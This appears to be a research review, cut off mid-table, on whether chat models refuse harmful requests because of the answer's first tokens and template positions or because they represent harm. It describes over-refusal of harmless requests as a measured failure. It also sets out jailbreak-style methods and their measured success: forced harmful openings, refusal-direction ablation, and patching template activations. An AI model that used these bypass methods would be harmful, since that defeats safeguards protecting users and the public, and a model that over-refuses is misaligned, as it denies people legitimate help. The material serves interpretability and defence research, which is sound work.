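# Do fine-tuned language models refuse because of token position or because they represent harm?

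## How a chat model refuses, and the two explanations

A chat model refuses when it declines a user's request. After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text it receives, including a request for help with a burglary. Developers who release a model to the public therefore train it further to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary questions. This training mostly works. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested 13 openly released chat models and found that they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests when nobody tampered with them.

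It is less clear what the model learns from this training. One explanation is that it learns a habit tied to particular positions in the text, either the first words of the answer or the fixed markers that chat software puts just before them. The other is that refusal depends on an internal representation of harm, which carries over to new wording, new topics and later points in an answer. Researchers have tried to decide between these explanations by testing models under unusual conditions and measuring what happens inside them.

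### One request, token by token

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026). The software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this step several hundred times to produce a long answer.

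Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give the example of a user who asks for detailed instructions on how to break into someone's house. The user types only this request, and the chat software wraps it in a chat template. The template adds a marker before the request to open the user's turn, and markers after it to close that turn and open the model's. These markers are also tokens, and they stay the same whatever the user writes.

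*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains why only the template tokens between the request and the answer matter for refusal. In a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all chat models, each position can take in information from earlier positions but not later ones. A template token that comes before the request therefore holds no information about it. The template tokens after the request can hold a summary of it, and the model predicts the first token of the answer from the last of them. The last instruction token, which is the final token of the user's own text, comes just before these template tokens.

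Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat answers the burglary request with 325 tokens, beginning "I cannot fulfill your request". A token's response position is its place in that answer, counted from the first token. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already produced, and a text that opens with "I cannot fulfill" seldom goes on to explain lock picking. Experimenters use this dependence in a forced-opening test, where they write the first words of the answer themselves and let the model continue. Nothing in the input marks those words as written by someone else.

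The dispute about refusal concerns response positions and template tokens, which are places relative to the parts of a conversation. A longer request shifts the index of every later token but leaves its place within the template or answer unchanged. These places have little to do with positional encodings, the numerical signals that give a transformer the order of its tokens. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inside of models, describes the usual current form of these encodings, which acts on the vectors that the attention mechanism uses to compare tokens.

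### What training does with refusals

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Models learn to refuse mainly during the first two.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers mix ordinary requests and answers with harmful requests that are answered with refusals. Training lowers the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the request, yₜ is the token at response position t, and the sum runs over the whole example answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the trained model gave safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. In preference fine-tuning, people or other models compare answers to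 the same request, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is usually a refusal.

The loss formula contains no term for harm. It rewards any internal arrangement that makes the right words likely after the right requests, so the same training could have produced either a habit of place or a use of harm representations. Nor can outsiders usually inspect the examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) (*Refuse without Refusal*) 

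concentrates on models that its researchers fine-tuned themselves for this reason, since the companies behind released chat models do not publish their safety data. Results vary widely between those models. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in the same paper's benchmark. Claims about why a released model refuses are therefore inferences from its behaviour and its internals.

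### Activations, probes and directions

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, typically several thousand, which it updates layer by layer. These numbers are called activations, and their running total is the residual stream. It starts as a vector x that represents the token alone. Each layer then adds to x the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts x into probabilities for the next token.

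A linear probe tests what information these vectors contain. The researcher collects activations for requests with known labels, such as harmful and harmless, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of the numbers. Success shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. As Zhang and colleagues write, "Decodability is not causality". Success also does not show that the information is about harm. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, a research report posted on a forum, warns that a high probe score may reflect differences between the two sets of prompts that are separable even before the model has learned anything.

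A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract averages. If μ is the mean activation over harmful requests and ν the mean over harmless ones, at the same layer and token position, the difference of means is

r = μ − ν.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful requests give (7, 1) and (1, 9), with mean (4, 5). Two harmless ones give (2, 0) and (0, 2), with mean (1, 1). Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the unit vector along it is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The component along r̂ is 5 and 7.8 for the harmful requests and 1.2 and 1.6 for the harmless ones, so a probe with a threshold of 3 would classify all four correctly.

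Steering adds the direction while the model runs. It turns the harmless activation (2, 0) into (5, 4), whose component along r̂ is 6.2, well on the harmful side. Ablation removes the direction by the rule x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂, which turns the harmful activation (7, 1) into (4, −3), whose component along r̂ is zero. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate r at every layer and every template token after the request, then picked the one that worked best. Ablating it disabled refusal, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests, so it is called the refusal direction.

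Ablation can show that a direction is necessary for a behaviour, and steering can show that it is sufficient, but neither shows what the direction represents. In the data used to compute r, the model refused nearly every harmful request and answered nearly every harmless one, so the subtraction mixes harm with refusal. Separating the two requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses (over-refusal). *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* used such cases to argue for a harm direction distinct from the refusal direction.

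### Patching

Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs each prompt once, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied activation carried enough information to change the answer.

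For refusal, Leong and colleagues pair a request about making a bomb with one about reading a book. They measure the indirect effect of an activation, which is the probability that the model complies with the bomb request after the patch minus the probability without the patch. Repeating this at different positions shows where the refusal depends on information that differs between the two requests. The requests differ in harm, topic and vocabulary, and the patch transfers all these differences together.

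The direction of copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests what is sufficient, while the reverse tests what is necessary. Suppose a model refuses only when two signals are both present. Copying just one into a harmless run would leave the answer unchanged, even though both are part of the mechanism. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the information lay elsewhere, but that conclusion would not be justified in this case. If either signal were enough by itself, removing one from a refused run would also change nothing, because the other would still produce the refusal.

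Combining the results of single patches into an account of a whole mechanism leaves a further gap. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether one component's measured effect stays the same when another component changes. For idealised linear connections and a family of cubic interactions, they prove that patching one site at a time misses 30% of the possible dimensions with two sites and 71.4% with five. The problem may be smaller in practice. In a known circuit of the small model GPT-2, changing an earlier component altered a later one's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. But that circuit tracks names in a sentence, so researchers can't assume the figure applies to refusal without testing it.

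### The two explanations and their predictions

According to the position explanation, safety training changed the model's behaviour mainly at a few fixed token positions, and refusal depends on the text at those positions taking its usual form. Qi and colleagues identify these as the first few response positions and call the result shallow safety alignment. Leong and colleagues point instead to the template tokens, and argue that models rely too heavily on information gathered there when they judge a request. The proposals are compatible, since the model computes the probabilities for the first response token at the last template token.

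The harm explanation requires more to be true than the position explanation does. The activations must separate harmful from harmless content even when the model refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one. This separation must also hold for unfamiliar wording and kinds of harm, and at later points in the answer. Finally, refusal must depend on the separation. Probes can support the first two requirements, but the last needs an intervention such as steering, ablation or patching.

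The table gives what each explanation predicts in its pure form.

| Test | Refusal depends on position | Refusal depends on a representation of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | The model continues the harmful answer, because training barely changed the later probabilities | The model breaks off and refuses partway through |
| Template removed | Refusals fall if the template tokens carry the decision; they persist if only the answer's first words matter | Refusals persist, because the request is the same |
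| Request reworded | No firm prediction: refusals fall if familiar wording sets them off | Refusals persist while the meaning stays the same |
| New kind of harm | No firm prediction: refusals fall if they depend on likeness to the training examples | Refusals extend to the new kind |
| Model fine-tuned again | Refusals disappear after little training, because only a few probabilities need to change | Refusals last longer, or harm remains readable in the activations after they disappear |

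Experimenters usually score these tests by the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Some instead count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method misses refusals worded unusually, so Arditi and colleagues added a second score, in which another model judges whether the answer is safe.

Removing the template is the hardest of the five tests to interpret. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removes it in stages: the markers of sequence and turn boundaries, the tags that name the user and the assistant, or the whole template. Without the template, a request no longer looks like one side of a conversation, and the model may continue the text instead of answering. Refusals could then fall because the model has lost the position where it computes whether to refuse,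 or because it has lost the cue to answer.

### Where the model decides, and what the decision uses

The two rows without a firm prediction show that the position explanation doesn't specify what information the model uses when it decides to refuse. Every conversation has the same template and every answer has a first word, so a model that refused on position alone would refuse everything. The decision must also depend on something in the request. The position explanation covers only where the model makes that decision, and the model could be using either a crude word list or a rich representation of harm to make it.

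Whether a model stops after a forced opening is poor evidence of whether it represents harm. A model could form a good representation of harm from the user's words but use it only at the last template token. It would refuse reworded requests and new kinds of harm, but would still fail the forced opening because it would not use the representation at any later token. Another model could check for a list of dangerous words at every response position. It might stop partway through a harmful answer, yet miss a politely worded request for the same thing and refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a process.

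*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures the decision and the content at separate tokens. It places the decision at the final template token, because that is the last token before the answer starts, and compares activations there with activations at the words of the content. In four open models, activations at the final template token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. At content positions in the same layers, the number is above 33 in all three models for which it is reported. Moral content is readable at the content positions, while the directions for refusing and for passing moral judgment appear at the final template token, so attention must carry whatever information the refusal uses from the content to that token. The measurement therefore concerns the model's first decision to refuse or comply, and does not show whether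 the model can decide again once it has begun to answer.

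## The view that refusal is tied to the start of the answer

Researchers who hold this view argue that safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin its answer to a harmful request. Qi and colleagues gave the view its best-known form in their account of shallow safety alignment. They acknowledge three earlier papers that noticed similar patterns, but went further by using the pattern to explain several known safety failures.

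A short calculation shows how little such training would have to change. The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer h to a request x is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ h₃ … | x, h₁),

where h₁ is the answer's first token. In Qi and colleagues' extreme case, training lowers the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model would then never produce the harmful answer on its own, and it would pass every test in which someone types a request and reads the reply. It would also complete the whole answer for anyone who supplied h₁.

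### Stock openings

Qi and colleagues sent chat models 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of misuse. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A chat version of Google's Gemma-7B opened 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

They then tested whether such phrases could make a model safe without any safety training. They used the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which have only been pretrained. They forced each answer to open with a refusal, let the model continue, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answer was harmful.

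| Forced opening | Harmful-answer rate, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful-answer rate, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any forced opening, the chat versions of the two models scored 0% and 2.1%. A forced opening of five words therefore made the Gemma base model about as safe on this benchmark as the version Google had trained to refuse. Qi and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a base model has already learned to continue a refusal as a refusal. Training can therefore take a shortcut by making a few openings more likely and leaving the rest of the answer to what the model has already learned.

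The experiment shows that the shortcut would work. Determining whether released models rely on it requires comparing each chat model with its base model.

### Where the chat model differs from its base

Qi and colleagues made this comparison with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p(v) be the probability that the chat model gives to token v at some response position, and q(v) the probability that the base model gives it after the same text. The divergence at that position is

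D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the two models agree exactly.

For illustration, suppose there are only two possible outcomes, a refusing word and anything else. At the first response position the chat model gives the refusing word a probability of 0.96 and the base model gives it 0.05. With natural logarithms,

D = 0.96 log(0.96 / 0.05) + 0.04 log(0.04 / 0.95) ≈ 2.71.

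At a later position the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.48, so

D = 0.50 log(0.50 / 0.48) + 0.50 log(0.50 / 0.52) ≈ 0.0008.

The divergence at the first position is more than 3,000 times as large.

To measure real models, Qi and colleagues used harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They ran both models over these answers and computed the divergence at every token. For Llama and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones.

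This curve shows divergence on harmful answers, so at position 20 both models have already received 19 tokens of one. Low divergence there means that once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as its base model would. The curve does not measure divergence in the later parts of a refusal.

The curve also mixes in things other than safety. A chat model differs from its base because of all its fine-tuning, including the training that made it polite and fond of lists. Bach and colleagues looked at the tokens that the base model still rated higher than the chat model did, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. The number of such tokens fell from 45 at early positions to 35 at later ones in harmful contexts, but it also fell from 30 to 25 in harmless ones. (For this count they paired a Llama 3 chat model with a Llama 3.1 base, so some of the difference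 may come from the change of release.)

The effect of position is also hard to separate from the effect of word choice, because certain words usually appear at the start of an answer. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to separate the two by computing, for each token type, the average divergence at the positions where it occurs and subtracting this from the divergence measured on the token itself. Qi and colleagues' curve lacks this correction, so part of its early peak may be due to particular words rather than their position.

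### Supplying the start of a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues also made Llama-2-7B-Chat begin its responses with the first tokens of their harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to 42.1% with 5 forced tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

Most of the rise comes within five tokens, as the view predicts, but the curve then flattens well short of 100%. Even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced no harmful result for 43% of the requests, so it is not close to the extreme case in which training changed only h₁. We can't tell from the rate alone whether the model broke off and refused in those cases or drifted into something harmless.

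The same account can explain harmful answers that occur without a forced opening. When researchers vary the settings that control how randomly the model samples tokens, and draw many answers to one request, some will start with an unusual word. If the model's protection against harm lies only in the opening, nothing then prevents the rest of the answer from being harmful. In a test of this kind, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 54.9% of the 330 requests.

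Newer models have the weakness too. Bach and colleagues measured a harmful-answer rate of 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after a forced opening of four tokens. When they penalised the tokens that the base model favoured at every step of the answer, the rate fell to 0.2%. This supports the idea that the model continues harmful answers because it stays close to its base model late in the answer, although such a strong penalty also changes the output in many other ways. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that forced openings raised the harmful-answer rate 3.4-fold on average across 32 open models released between 2023 and 2025, with large differences between model families.

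### Refusal position bias

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, start from the training examples instead of the output probabilities. In safety data, phrases such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" nearly always appear within the first few tokens of the answer. They call this refusal position bias and expect it to cause two problems. First, the model has to decide whether to refuse from the request alone, which may not contain enough information. If someone hides a harmful aim inside a programming task, for example, the harm may become clear only as the model writes the code. Second, the model gets no training in refusing later in the answer. As a result, they argue, it may come to "rely heavily on position-specific features", which states the position explanation as directly as anything in the literature.

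Evidence for this view comes from answers to 800 harmful requests disguised with six attack methods. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct refused 480 times, and 478 of those refusals began within the first five tokens. The 70B version refused 443 times, and 441 of those refusals began that early.

Early refusals are weak evidence by themselves, because a model with a perfect grasp of harm would also refuse straight away whenever the request itself made the harm clear. The answers that did not open with a refusal are more informative. The 8B model refused later in only 2 of 322 such answers, and the 70B model in 2 of 359. These rates are very low, even allowing that some of the answers were probably harmless and gave the model no reason to stop, and that the count relies on finding refusal words, so it would miss an answer that quietly changed course.

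The counts cannot support the remark about features. Yuan and colleagues observed where refusals appear in the text, and a model could produce this pattern by using either its position or its estimate of harm at the first token. They also attribute the pattern to the data, while *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to the way left-to-right models learn.

### How far recent models show the pattern

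Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the first few tokens of a model's refusals "safety trigger tokens" in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. When they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". They later collected 72 refusals from each of several newer models, and every refusal from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 began with "I". This is not very surprising, since "I" is the natural first word when declining something in English, but it does distinguish refusals from ordinary answers. In *SDialog* (2025), which describes a software toolkit, the most likely first token of answers to harmless requests was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26.

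Stock refusal phrases have become less common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 harmful requests each. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0–4%. Fixed templates were typical of older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Yet models still refuse early in the answer, and only 3% of refusals put an explanation specific to the request before the refusing words. That figure is somewhat uncertain because the model that labelled the answers agreed only moderately with human annotators on this feature. It also comes mostly from plain requests, which any competent model should refuse early.

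Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before their answer, fit the pattern less well. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all their responses to harmful requests opened with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model refused in the end. Still, forcing the response to start with the word "Safety" cut the harmful-answer rate from 37.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in another.

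"Safety" has a meaning, so this result does not isolate the effect of position. Yang and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, in which they trained an artificial token to make the model safer and placed it either just before the first generated token or at the very front of the prompt, with the same data and settings. In the 8B model, the harmful-answer rate was 2.2% with the token next to the answer and 41.9% with it at the front. Position clearly mattered here, but there is more than one possible explanation. A token at the front holds no information about the request, whereas one at the end can combine its own effect with what the model has already computed about the request.

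Training can also move the sensitive position. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained Llama and Qwen models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision, then the reply. The trained models diverged from the originals throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and progressively less during the reply. When the experimenters forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe in every case, even before the training. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a reasoning model was trained to diverge from its base model throughout both its reasoning and its answer to harmful requests, and the reported divergence stayed high in both.

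Diffusion language models can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order. *A2D* (2025) found that the divergence between safety-trained and base versions of these models also decays, but over the steps of generation, and that it does so under several fill-in orders. Together with Ma and colleagues' result, this suggests that the first five positions in the text are not special in themselves. They matter in ordinary chat models because that is where the model settles on refusing or answering.

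### What the first token depends on

There is good evidence for two parts of the shallow alignment view: training changed the output most at the start of the answer, and most of the models tested correct themselves poorly after that point. This doesn't establish that refusal is only a habit of starting answers a certain way, as proponents sometimes claim, because how the model starts depends on the request. The KL curves and forced openings don't measure what information the model takes from the request.

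Gu and colleagues' experiments with trigger tokens provide more direct evidence on this. They forced the first token to be "I" and tested the models on harmful requests that another model had reworded to get past refusal. For Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama, the rate of harmful answers fell from 88% to 6%. Forcing the neutral word "Hi" instead lowered it only to 46%, so displacing the usual compliant opening does not explain the full effect of "I". Gu and colleagues conclude that "I" activates a safety pattern learned in training.

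Forcing an answer to begin with "I" mostly doesn't make models refuse harmless requests, as it should if the token were a switch for refusal. When asked how to wrap a present, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued from the forced "I" with "I'm glad you asked!" and gave instructions. On 250 harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous, forcing "I" raised the refusal rate from 41.2% to 42.4% for Llama 2, from 34% to 36% for Vicuna and from 2% to 4% for Qwen2.5. Only Gemma 2 showed a sizeable increase, from 12% to 20.8%. The forced "I" makes refusal more likely, but the user's request still influences whether the model continues with "cannot" or "'m glad", and perhaps influences later tokens too.

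A smaller test supports the same conclusion. Gu and colleagues tried to push four models from "I" into a friendly offer of help on 20 harmful requests, and none gave a harmful answer. In the example they print, Llama 2 opened with "I'm happy to help!" and then declined in the next sentence. Refusing was easier here than after Qi and colleagues' forced openings, which contained part of the harmful answer, but the example shows that a model can still refuse after a compliant first sentence.

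Locating the refusing words inside the model does not settle the matter either. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which began 87 of 91 refusals with "I'm sorry, but I". In ten of these refusals, "sorry" became the top candidate for its position only at layers 22–23 of 28. According to the paper, this shows where the words emerge, not where refusal is determined. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, similarly cautions that studies tracing refusal to a few components do not show that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter".

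There is evidence that the decision whether to refuse forms before the model generates its first token. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in open-ended and multiple-choice form. The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones, where the answer had to be a letter, even when the question was one that Llama usually refused in open-ended form.

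The difference between open-ended and multiple-choice questions was already present in Llama's activations before it wrote anything. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the letter took the place where "I" would have gone. Epifantsev and colleagues measured how closely the activations pointed along the refusal direction, on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment. They took this measurement five tokens before the end of the prompt, where the user's words have ended and the template tokens begin. Questions that Llama usually refused scored 0.11–0.12 in open-ended form and about 0.035 as multiple choice, close to the 0.03 of harmless requests. The demand for a letter thus lowered the refusal signal even though the hazardous subject stayed the same. Disabling the ten attention components that most favoured the answer letters raised the probability of "I" from under 0.01 to about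 0.05, so choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing, though most of the effect remained.

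## The view that refusal is tied to the chat template

In Epifantsev and colleagues' experiment, the refusal signal already differed between two forms of the same question where the template tokens begin. Leong and colleagues explain refusal by the model's heavy reliance on these tokens. They regard this reliance as a shortcut learned in safety training, which they call template-anchored safety alignment, and argue that it makes a model vulnerable to anything that disturbs those few positions.

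Llama 3 has five such tokens: a marker that ends the user's turn, the word "assistant" between two more markers, and a blank line. Training can attach refusal to a fixed string unrelated to safety. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that putting "Thank you for asking!" before every answer in a set of safety examples made the trained model refuse harmless requests more often. But since harmless answers follow the same template, the shortcut must depend on the information about the request in the activations at these tokens.

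### Attention from the last template token

A transformer layer contains many attention heads. At each position, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones, and takes in information in proportion to the weights. Leong and colleagues examined the weights at the last template token. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and computed, for each head and each region of the text,

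δ = α(harmful) − α(harmless),

where α is the average weight that the head gives to the region.

The six models tested were Gemma 2 in two sizes, Llama-2-7B-Chat, two Llama 3 models and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Across the models, some attention heads gave the template much more weight when the request was harmful, and few gave it much less. Some heads also gave the request itself much less weight when it was harmful, and few gave it much more. One head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request and to the word "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

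The average shifts are modest, and one model does not fit the account well. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the request lost 0.05 of the attention weight and the template gained 0.045. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the request lost 0.178, but the template gained only 0.025, and nearly all the rest went to the first token of the text. Attention heads often put their weight on that token when no other token holds useful information. Leong and colleagues call this case a "unique supplement" to their account, though it looks more like an exception.

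### Replacing what the template tokens hold

Attention weights show which positions a head attends to, but not whether the answer depends on them, so Leong and colleagues used patching. In each head, every position has a vector, called a value, which attention can carry to later positions. The researchers ran the model on a harmful request up to the last template token and replaced the values in one region with those from a harmless request. They left the last template token unpatched because they measured the result there, using a difference-of-means probe for compliance. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy on average.

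Replacing the template's values in a few important heads moved the measure a long way towards compliance. Replacing the request's values in the same heads did little, and in most of the models a large gap between the two effects remained as more heads were patched.

The words of the request still matter. When the experimenters replaced the request's values, the template tokens kept the information they had already received from the harmful request. The experiment compares two routes by which information can reach the last template token: directly from the request, or through the template tokens in between. The second route carries more of the information that determines whether the model complies.

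Leong and colleagues also tested whole answers. At every step of the answer, they replaced the template's values in a share of the heads with values from a harmless request, leaving the user's words unchanged. They chose the share for each model using one set of requests and tested it on another. The models complied about as often as they did under three published attacks, or more often. The difference was especially large for the two Llama 3 models, which resisted some of the attacks well. Leong and colleagues suggest that models that seem this safe may depend more on the shortcut. But the comparison is uneven, because the attacks could change only the text of the prompt, while the patch changed the model's internal state at every step.

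In one patched answer to a harmful request, Llama-3-8B-Instruct began with "A simple math problem!" and then gave the harmful answer. The opening apparently came from the harmless request that supplied the patched values. The template tokens therefore seem to hold a general summary of the request, including its topic, which the model seems to use to start its answer. The model could still get the subject of the harmful request from the user's words.

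### Moving the check into the answer

Leong and colleagues also trained harm probes at the template tokens of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied them while the model was under attack. At every template position, successful attacks lowered the share of activations that the probes classified as harmful. In failed attacks, the share at the last few positions started low but rose sharply in the middle layers. Like the refusal direction, these probes may mix harm with refusal. Other work finds different information at the last instruction token and at the template tokens.

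The probes also worked outside the template. Some from the middle layers distinguished harmful from harmless answers fairly accurately over the first 50 response positions. This suggested a way to detach the safety mechanism from the template: run the probe at each token of the answer, and steer the model towards refusal whenever it detects harm. If x is the activation, d the probe's direction, λ a threshold and α a strength, the rule is

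x′ = x + αd if x · d > λ, and x′ = x otherwise.

The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Model | Attack | Usual model | With the check in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Fixed role-play prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Machine-generated suffix | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Request rewritten by another model | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed role-play prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
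| Llama-3-8B | Machine-generated suffix | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Request rewritten by another model | 56.6% | 16.2% |

These are large reductions, although the comparison covers only harmful requests and doesn't measure over-refusal. Leong and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept because it works around the learned shortcut without removing it. The result also supports the harm explanation. A direction computed from requests at the template also identifies harm in text the model is writing, so it cannot be specific to the template. The untreated models contained the same information, but it mostly didn't lead them to refuse.

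### Template tokens in the middle of an answer

If a model assesses harm at the template tokens, inserting those tokens elsewhere should trigger a new assessment. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment* by interrupting answers and inserting the assistant header, the part of the template that normally opens the model's turn.

They first tested how well a linear probe could detect harm at the inserted header tokens. They cut each answer to 500 tokens and took a sample every 25 tokens, which gave about 600,000 training samples. They trained one probe on the activations at the header and another on those at the last token of the answer so far. The header probes classified more than 99.5% of validation samples correctly in models from several families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Probes at the last answer token consistently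 did worse. In a two-dimensional projection of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, harmful and harmless answers moved further apart at the header as the answers grew longer, but became more mixed at the content tokens.

The probe's near-perfect accuracy could partly reflect differences between the sources of the answers rather than their harmfulness. The harmful answers came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply, while the harmless ones came from two public collections of conversations.

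Zhang and colleagues then used the observation to build two safety methods. In the first, the software copies the unfinished answer at regular intervals, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer. The second method skips the extra writing and stops the answer if the header probe detects harm.

The researchers tested both methods deep into an answer, using forced openings of dozens to 2,500 tokens. At 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B alone refused 0% to 1.3% of requests on four benchmarks. Inserting the header raised this to 79.2% to 93.6%, and the probe stopped at least 99.7% of the answers on every benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a forced opening of 100 tokens. Anthropic's interface doesn't let outsiders insert the header directly, so the researchers added an extra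 assistant message containing only the word "assistant". This restored refusal to at least 90% at every depth tested.

The forced openings came from the same fine-tuned GPT model as the harmful training data, so they can't rule out that the probe detects that model's writing style. Tests in which the attacked model wrote its own harmful answers are better evidence, because a style detector would be unlikely to do well on them. Four kinds of attack succeeded against Gemma-2-9B 76.5% of the time on average, and 2.0% when the probe was running. The probe also flagged at most 1.8% of answers on any of seven ordinary benchmarks, and 0.4% on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

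The results offer some support for each explanation. Supporting the position explanation, a model that had been writing a harmful answer for hundreds of tokens stopped when a few formatting tokens appeared, although they added nothing about the topic. In one example from Gemma, internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful answer and became active at the inserted header.

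The probe results support the harm explanation. The inserted header was the same in every answer, so its activations could differ between harmful and harmless answers only because of the text before it. A habit attached to the header alone could not produce these differences, which generalised to new benchmarks and to depths five times greater than in the probe's training data. The probe also detected harm at the header in many cases where the model did not go on to refuse. Under the same four attacks, the probe reduced the attack success rate against Ministral-8B from 98.0% to 2.0%, while inserting the header and letting the model continue reduced it only to 60.0%.

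A direct question can also elicit the judgment. Zhang and colleagues compared their methods with an older one that asks the model whether its previous response was harmful. On Gemma-2-9B, after 500 forced tokens, the question led to refusal in 95.0% to 99.2% of cases, a higher rate than the header produced on each of the four benchmarks.

### Changing the template

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, had earlier found that a model's safety depends on the format of its prompts. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 400 direct harmful requests and counted only answers that GPT-4 gave the highest score for harm. Removing the markers around the user's turn raised the rate of these answers from 2.75% to 11.75% with a minimal chat template, and from 4.75% to 16.25% with a template that added instructions. The markers therefore contribute to safety, but even without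 them, more than 80% of requests didn't produce an answer with the highest harm score, so refusal can't depend only on the template tokens.

In the main experiments, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless school mathematics problems and varied the template in both training and testing. One template put Meta's recommended safety prompt before the request. The table gives harmful-answer rates for three of the templates.

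| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with plain chat template | Tested with added instructions | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
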